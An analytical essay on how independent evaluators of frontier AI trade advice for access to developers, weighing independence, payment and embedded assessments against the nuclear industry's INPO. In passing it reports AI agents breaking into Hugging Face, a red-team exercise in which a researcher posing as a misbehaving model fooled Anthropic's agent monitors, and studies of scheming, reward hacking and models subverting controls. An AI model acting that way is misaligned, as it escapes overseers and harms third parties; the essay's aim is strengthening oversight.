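# Trading Advice for Access in Independent AI Safety Assessment

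## What evaluators need from AI companies and what they can offer in return

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. Outside evaluators also assess the models so that governments, customers and the public don't have to rely only on developers' claims. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

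Evaluators need the developer's help because only the developer can provide an unreleased model, its training records or time with the engineers who built it. Often no law requires the company to provide these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists drawbacks of cooperating for the company, which include the staff time required, the risk that trade secrets leak and possible delays to a release.

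Companies give evaluators access partly because a favorable outside assessment is more credible than their own. But an evaluator also learns things that the developer would like to know, such as where a safeguard fails, which test measures the wrong thing, or which step in a safety argument does not hold. The evaluator can share these findings privately in exchange for access. However, other people rely on the evaluator's verdict, and they want it from someone with no reason to please the company.

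AI developers regard advice as part of an evaluator's work. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists "actionable recommendations that can meaningfully inform developer decision-making" among the features of an effective outside assessment.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

"Third-party assessment" covers two kinds of work, which Buck Shlegeris (2026) of Redwood Research calls fact generation and evidence analysis. In fact generation, the evaluator runs a test to find out, for instance, how well a model writes attack code or whether a determined user can get past its safety filters. In evidence analysis, the evaluator takes facts that mostly come from the developer and judges whether they support a conclusion. METR's tests for dangerous capabilities are fact generation, while its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own model was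 evidence analysis.

Shlegeris suspects that once the risks are serious, outsiders will produce only a small share of the important facts and companies will report the rest. An analyst would then be several steps removed from any measurement. He doubts that one organisation should do both testing and analysis, because the skills differ so much. Testers need access to the model, while analysts need documents and people who will answer questions about them.

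Analysts often rely on evidence they aren't allowed to share. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as a criticism, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they leave out. A reader who is told only that things look fine, based on private facts, has little to go on except the evaluator's reputation. The evaluator's independence therefore matters more when it relies more heavily on confidential material.

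The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments into three kinds by what the developer gets from them. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own assessment by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They may test the same safety claims with their own methods. Or they may "supplement" the developer's staff by designing specialised tests for internal use or providing extra staff during busy periods. Supplementing is much closer to consulting than to checking, because nobody outside the company has to learn anything from it.

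### How deep access goes

Charnock and colleagues split access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model and how long it has. For the first they use three grades:

- With black-box access the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought".
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of the evaluator's choosing.
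- White-box access opens up the model's internal activity in full and lets the evaluator intervene in it.

When a model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. An evaluator who can only query the public product will struggle to tell which. Testing a version without the refusal training resolves much of this uncertainty, and a developer can supply one even under black-box access. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result still depends on how skilfully the evaluator asks. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, which gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. White-box methods sometimes uncover behaviour that extensive questioning had not revealed.

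Shallow access therefore does most damage to reassuring conclusions. If an evaluator coaxes a dangerous answer out of a model through the plainest interface, it has found something. If it finds nothing, the danger may be absent or the evaluator may not have been able to reach it. Charnock and colleagues call the second case a false negative. (They expect better access to reduce false alarms too, since evaluators could repeat their tests and put the results in context.)

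Developers can also vary how much information they share about the model. At a minimum, a developer can give an assurance about its internal test results. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At most, a developer can share the complete reports and transcripts, which let an evaluator see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

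Evaluators also need enough time. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run the ones that failed.

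*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine the company as well as the model, because a model can do harm inside a firm that never releases it. It proposes giving auditors governance records, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. It grades the outcome on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible and places the best current practice at level one.

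A few evaluators have worked inside a company with access like an employee's. These embedded assessments let evaluators see internal systems firsthand, but they also give the developer more to lose from a leak or an embarrassing report, and more reason to ask what it gets in return.

### The forms that advice takes

The simplest form of advice is a private report. METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and wrote a confidential report for each company before publishing anything. If a developer receives such findings before it releases a model, it can still act on them.

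Evaluators also advise on how to test. In 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it ran large experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the infrastructure to run such experiments, so it asked outsiders to review its methods instead. The reviewers pointed out gaps that mattered to the release decision, and OpenAI says it addressed them. METR was one of the reviewers, and its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

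Evaluators can also offer help less directly related to testing, such as advice on a developer's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR developed an early version of the idea and reported in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, that it had advised many of the leading developers on their frameworks. METR (2025) has also released a framework template with sample wording that any company may copy for free.

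Evaluators can also offer a company's security team useful findings about specific weaknesses. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The result was also partly reassuring, because the monitors would have caught the attack almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

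Lastly, an evaluator can supply tools or labour. METR gives away Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and the supplementary testing that the Frontier Model Forum describes is a form of labour.

Some of these forms of advice are harder to give up than others. An evaluator that finds a flaw in a safeguard can hardly withhold it from the people who could fix it. But it can test models for years without helping to write a safety framework that it may later have to judge.

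### Advice for money and advice for access

Accounting firms have long sold consulting to companies they audit. Arthur Andersen notoriously earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, according to Tech Policy Press. Evaluators who advise in return for access are in a different position, at least formally. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers.

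The evaluator does use a significant number of free tokens from AI companies. Developers measure and charge for model use in tokens, so this gift has a market price, which makes the distinction between money and access less clear than it first appears.

Access can make an evaluator dependent on a company even when no fee is involved, perhaps more so than a fee would. A consultant who loses one client can look for another, but an evaluator who loses access to a company's unreleased models cannot get it elsewhere. Fees also appear in the accounts, where an outsider can ask about them, while goodwill does not.

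Evaluators differ in how much they depend on their relationships with developers. Shlegeris calls exclusion from official dealings with developers "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" for Redwood. METR, by contrast, acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies.

### Independence, candour and the five threats

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) divides an assessor's independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or in fact, means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise one's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity or objectivity had suffered. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), explains that an auditor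 needs both because investors have to trust the auditor's report and cannot see into the auditor's mind.

A candid evaluator reports every material finding, including unwelcome ones, to the people who rely on the assessment. An evaluator could think independently and still not be candid if it had signed an agreement to keep quiet.

IESBA sorts the dangers to independence into five threats. They carry over to AI with little strain.

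| Threat | What happens | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the assessor | An evaluator softens a finding because its next project needs the same developer's models |
| Self-review | The assessor fails to judge properly its own or a colleague's earlier work | An evaluator helps to write a safety framework and later reports on whether it is adequate |
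| Advocacy | The assessor promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers | An evaluator defends a developer's safeguards before legislators, then tests them |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic or too accepting | After weeks in the developer's office, a tester accepts an engineer's explanation of an odd result without checking it |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively | A developer hints that a harsh report would end early access to its models |

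Under IESBA's scheme, the self-interest threat covers "a financial or other interest", so it still applies to an evaluator that refuses money but wants access. One circumstance can also create several threats at once. Even without fees, weeks of friendly work on a company's safety framework might create self-review and familiarity threats, along with some self-interest if the evaluator hopes to return.

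Under the IESBA code, an accountant who finds a threat has to judge how serious it is, then remove its cause, reduce it to a level that a reasonable and informed outsider would accept, or turn the work down.

### From informal pilots to work inside the companies

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals and still part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Its access was limited. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 work, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested. That September the group set out the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", as the first safety frameworks were known. So from its first year, this small organisation was both testing models and shaping the policies that would govern them.

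After people began to describe METR as an auditor, it publicly rejected the title in 2024, writing that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work had been informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have them.

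In 2024 and early 2025, METR evaluated more models with their developers' cooperation, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, usually before release. Access changed more in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for the Frontier Risk Report. METR considered the terms more independent than those of earlier outside evaluations. In October 2026 METR published the results of a second embedded exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

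The first of these exercises, the one at Anthropic, began when a member of Anthropic's staff proposed it separately from METR's risk assessment. METR then used what its researcher had learned there as evidence in the public report.

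## Access, payment and advice in current AI assessments

Until autumn 2026, outsiders who worked inside a frontier developer stayed only briefly. On METR's first visit, in March, one researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic and covered only "a subset" of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, according to METR.

The second visit followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. They spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR's feedback led fairly directly to this better access, since both return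 visits dealt with problems it had raised in earlier reports on the investigation. The first addressed uncertainty about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the second addressed gaps in the transcripts.

OpenAI also limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, and its own investigation and planned fixes. Within those limits, the investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and a record of over 70,000 messages and files.

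### What Anthropic promised and what it has given

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much larger arrangement, in which each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside the banks they oversee. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

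Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quickly objected to the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Withdrawal would now be more embarrassing, though, because Amodei has publicly committed the company to "ongoing" access.

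Other chief executives made similar commitments that month, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Frontier companies also made a looser promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

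Anthropic published the update on 15 October, announcing that a METR team had begun work. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that they have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. In return, METR assesses the company's risks and publishes the results. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the results, as Boero (2026) pointed out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. These descriptions of METR's access all come from Anthropic's own announcement, so they show what the company says it offers and are not yet evidence of what the team could see in practice.

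Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because there are limits on what it can publish. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company has. Evaluators can study this material in private and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

METR and Anthropic had already made a smaller version of this exchange. Over the previous year, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's later review of the February 2026 report, Anthropic provided redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers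 to about two dozen questions.

Part of what METR provided in that later exchange was advice. After criticising the section on AI systems automating research, METR wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further update if the final text differed materially (METR, 2026). This gave Anthropic a chance to repair its argument, and readers got both versions of the review. Despite giving this advice, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

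### Anthropic's test of independence

Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and in how such assessments go wrong, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour. It also wants them to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of the criterion because it takes no money from AI companies. Whether it meets the operational part depends on how broadly one reads "operational". The METR team relies on Anthropic for its workspace, equipment and models. If Anthropic sent the team home, this assessment would stop, but METR would survive as an organisation. On a strict reading, no embedded evaluator could meet the criterion, because embedded evaluators work inside the company by design. It makes more sense to require only that the evaluator could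 survive as an organisation without the company.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises the opposite difficulty. Losing Anthropic as a client would barely affect it, but Anthropic is paying it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty will evaluate models, assess their alignment, test their safeguards and red-team them (attack them deliberately to find weaknesses). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These sums do not show what Anthropic will pay for an assessment.

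In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation and said it would prefer pooled or government money to paying the evaluator itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI. Anthropic counts this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how organisations use the models in practice, but a firm that earns money from AI adoption also gains when customers trust AI products. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they assess. They also asked evaluators to refuse payment that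 depends on the findings, but not all payment. Anthropic's fee to Accenture is acceptable by that standard, and the harder question is how much other business the two companies do together.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

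### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations have quite different jobs, only some of which resemble an outside check.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the smallest task and has described its terms in the most detail. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December. They will study the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI will provide:

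- privileged access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought
- a selection of its non-public alignment evaluations
- many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs
- the documents in which it argues that its models are safe.

Transluce can also run some of its own tests. It will give its findings to both OpenAI and the public, so OpenAI receives an expert critique of its testing methods and any credibility the published report brings.

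OpenAI controls several parts of the arrangement. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with that committee directly. These are real protections, although each ends with a body connected to OpenAI.

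Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will send a larger team for longer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access to models, versions of them saved partway through training, relevant training data, records of its interventions, and monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo can also talk to researchers who can explain this material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms at length.

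METR's agreement covers two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. OpenAI picked the run, but METR will set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to carry out. It will be able to question saved versions of the model, read what the model did in training and testing, and see the monitoring records. The two sides have agreed only in preliminary form to the second assessment, which would return to OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR had recently stress-tested that system.

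Goodfire is an interpretability company, which means it analyses what happens inside AI models. Its researchers will use their own software platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and the description supports that reading. The work may well make the models safer, but its main purpose is to help the developer, and public reporting is a by-product. It therefore belongs with the "supplementing" work that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

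### How the access compares with Altman's pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised more on 12 September, after Amodei's essay, when he pledged that independent evaluators would have employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems. In November OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, though he accepts that the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

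The most obvious gap is in how freely assessors can talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes an interview with Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. On Von Arx's reading of the terms, only two of the four organisations could really talk to OpenAI's employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo has a list of pre-approved contacts. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It would therefore be hard for an employee to report something awkward without the company knowing.

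Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". An engineer may casually mention a system that the assessor had never heard of, whereas assessors use documents to answer questions they already know to ask. Transluce can request extra access, but this does not solve the problem, because people rarely ask for things they don't know exist.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, stressed that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but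 they have not settled the details.

How serious the shortfall is depends on the question each assessor has to answer. Transluce wants to know whether certain tests work, and can probably learn a good deal about that from the tests, transcripts and models. An assessor who wanted to know whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments would need to see how the company behaves from day to day, and scoped access is poorly suited to that. Amodei's essay gave embedded evaluators this second job, but none of the four OpenAI agreements centres on it.

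Duration matters for the same reason. GovAI recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are short by comparison. A company that knows when its assessors will leave can postpone some decisions until then.

The evaluators had asked for more access. The signatories of the September open letter wanted the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity, two months before Transluce announced its pilot. At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access. Apollo wrote that outsiders had often tested only the final version of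 a model, which could not have revealed problems that arose earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face incident. Apollo then accepted a pilot "with scoped rules of access".

Accepting can still be reasonable, since partial access to unreleased models and training records is far better than what outsiders had before, and both organisations have openly said their access is limited. But it also shows how little bargaining power they have, because they took the work without the conditions they had publicly said were necessary.

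### Voluntary agreements with government institutes

Government evaluators also rely on cooperation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Advice was part of the arrangement from the start, as the institute said it planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

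The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, with each institute running its own tests. The tests covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI also works with both institutes.

Governments fund both institutes, so neither needs a developer's money or donors who approve of its relations with developers. Under a voluntary agreement, however, a company can still refuse to give access to its next model. A government can put pressure on a company in ways a nonprofit can't, such as by proposing regulation, and this probably makes refusal less attractive. An institute's access may therefore depend on whether its government wants to use that pressure.

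### Payments, free tokens and investments

METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. It also names the UK AI Security Institute, another evaluator that relies on voluntary access, among its funders. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

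METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they support more than the assessment of the company that gave them. Its funding statement doesn't give a total for them, but METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits on the Hugging Face investigation.

That is a large gift for a single investigation, but less than one per cent of the $71 million. METR could probably buy tokens for public models if the companies stopped giving them away, but not for internal ones. The dollar value of the credits therefore understates METR's dependence on the companies for work on unreleased models and perhaps overstates it for the rest of its work.

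OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it may pay them directly, subsidise the cost of using its models, or do both. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct kind of financial influence. But an assessor who hopes for another contract may still care whether the client was happy with the last one.

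OpenAI did not publish the amounts or identify which assessors had accepted money. It did publish excerpts from its contracts, in which the assessor is a "Supplier" who performs "Services" and the terms of the agreement are confidential. A tester under such a contract could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. The recent arrangements allow more disclosure. METR secured the right to describe the broad terms of the Hugging Face investigation, and Apollo and Transluce can explain the conditions of their pilots.

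Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their pilot. OpenAI is paying for the computing and providing devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. Transluce's announcement does not specify the value of that computing or whether OpenAI could end the six-week pilot early.

Commercial products create another kind of tie. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and part of its task at OpenAI is to judge whether the company's monitoring would catch a model that tried to subvert its controls. A finding that the monitoring is weak could help Apollo attract customers. If OpenAI ever bought Watcher, Apollo could end up assessing its own product. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, stress-testing training that OpenAI designed to stop models from scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals). It now has to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages such behaviour.

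Goodfire has financial links to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so Goodfire now works inside a rival of one of its shareholders. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Anthropic's stake gives Goodfire no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, and OpenAI might worry more about its secrets than about its reputation. But Goodfire's owners could gain from staying on good terms with OpenAI as a possible buyer, even after refusing one approach. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

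Anthropic's test of independence would not cover either link. The test is whether the evaluator owns shares in the developer, but at Goodfire a developer owns shares in the evaluator. The open letter comes closer to covering this, since its signatories ruled out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, but a minority investment may not count as ownership in that sense.

### The arrangements side by side

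The developer controls access in every arrangement in the table. OpenAI can let a pilot expire and choose someone else for the next one, so it doesn't have to expel an evaluator it dislikes.

| Arrangement | What the developer gives | What the evaluator gives | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks for one person, with a subset of monitoring and security systems | Attacks on those systems and a list of weaknesses | METR's donors | Fixed visit, now over |
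| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site for three people, with transcripts and messages from dates that OpenAI chose | Private feedback and a public report | METR's donors; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in credits | OpenAI decided on each return visit |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people, with equipment and workspace | Published risk assessments | METR's donors; METR takes free tokens but no company funding | Anthropic can withdraw access; METR can leave |
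| Accenture at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests | Anthropic pays Accenture; each plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic controls both access and payment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | A critique of OpenAI's alignment tests, for the company and the public | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Expires after six weeks; terms for stopping early not stated in Transluce's announcement |
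| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months for six people, with selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two public reports on whether models subvert controls | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; its general policy is to offer assessors pay | Expires after four months; OpenAI controls access |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | An alignment assessment, and probably a second test of the monitoring system | METR's donors; METR takes free tokens but no company funding | OpenAI controls access; the second assessment is only a preliminary agreement |
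| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to model internals and training runs | Monitoring and debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors pay; Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire | OpenAI controls access |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Models before and after release | Test results and feedback on safety | Governments | Either side, since cooperation is voluntary |

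## How giving advice can improve an assessment

The UK AI Security Institute considers feedback to developers one purpose of outside testing. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes evaluators as both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" in making systems safer.

The institute also thought the science was not mature enough for outside evaluators to certify that a system is safe. That makes the partnership easier to defend, because a helpful relationship does less damage if nobody treats the results as certification of safety.

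A stronger argument for trading advice for access is that advice improves the assessment itself. The company's staff may explain more to an evaluator that helps them, and the evaluator may learn things from advising that it can use in testing. A private warning also gives the company time to fix a fault before it hurts anyone.

### Why people talk to someone who can help

Engineers who expect help from an assessor have more reason to start with whatever isn't working. If they expect only a verdict, they have good reason to show finished work and answer just the question asked.

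The US nuclear power industry has relied on this idea for more than four decades. After part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund through dues and govern through a board of their executives. INPO both assesses plants and helps them improve.

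The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write and review its report.

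INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive privately. Once a year, its president gathers all the chief executives in a closed room and shows them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant received a 4 has to explain why on the spot. INPO shares general lessons with its members without naming the plant.

INPO's reviews are hidden from the public, but a bad one still has consequences because the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can also see the ratings and charges the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance.

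### What confidentiality gained and what it cost

INPO's officials say this frankness depends on confidentiality. They told GAO's auditors that publication would make utilities defensive, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a GAO report for Congress. A utility might then aim to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, instead of trying to do better than the law requires.

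A consumer group challenged this reasoning when it sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on safety incidents. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), witnesses for the NRC and INPO told the United States District Court for the District of Columbia that the reports were valuable because plant staff reflected critically on their own and their colleagues' mistakes. The group replied that plants already filed truthful incident reports that anyone could read, and that workers had more to fear from their employers, who received INPO's reports anyway, than from the public.

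The judge ruled for the NRC but wrote that no number of witnesses could settle in advance whether people would become less candid. It was enough that both organisations believed they would, and that INPO would stop sharing its reports voluntarily. An appeals court also protected the reports. According to ELR's summary of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), it did so because INPO supplied them voluntarily and would not customarily publish them. Neither ruling established that confidentiality makes people more candid.

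Nuclear plants did become safer. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none in 2007. Workers' collective radiation dose fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the industry after Three Mile Island, presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. However, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from keeping its reviews confidential. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC was changing its own inspections in the same period.

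The public's loss of information is easier to document. GAO found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the plants. One of these notices would have described badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The NRC published about 90 notices a year, so it still released most warnings, and plants had to report many of the underlying facts publicly. But readers could not learn that the NRC thought these problems might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already issued a warning.

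The advocacy group Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated.

INPO's reviews also replaced some public oversight. In the early 1980s the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO had begun doing something similar. By 1991, however, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. More recently, Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's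 strong safety culture.

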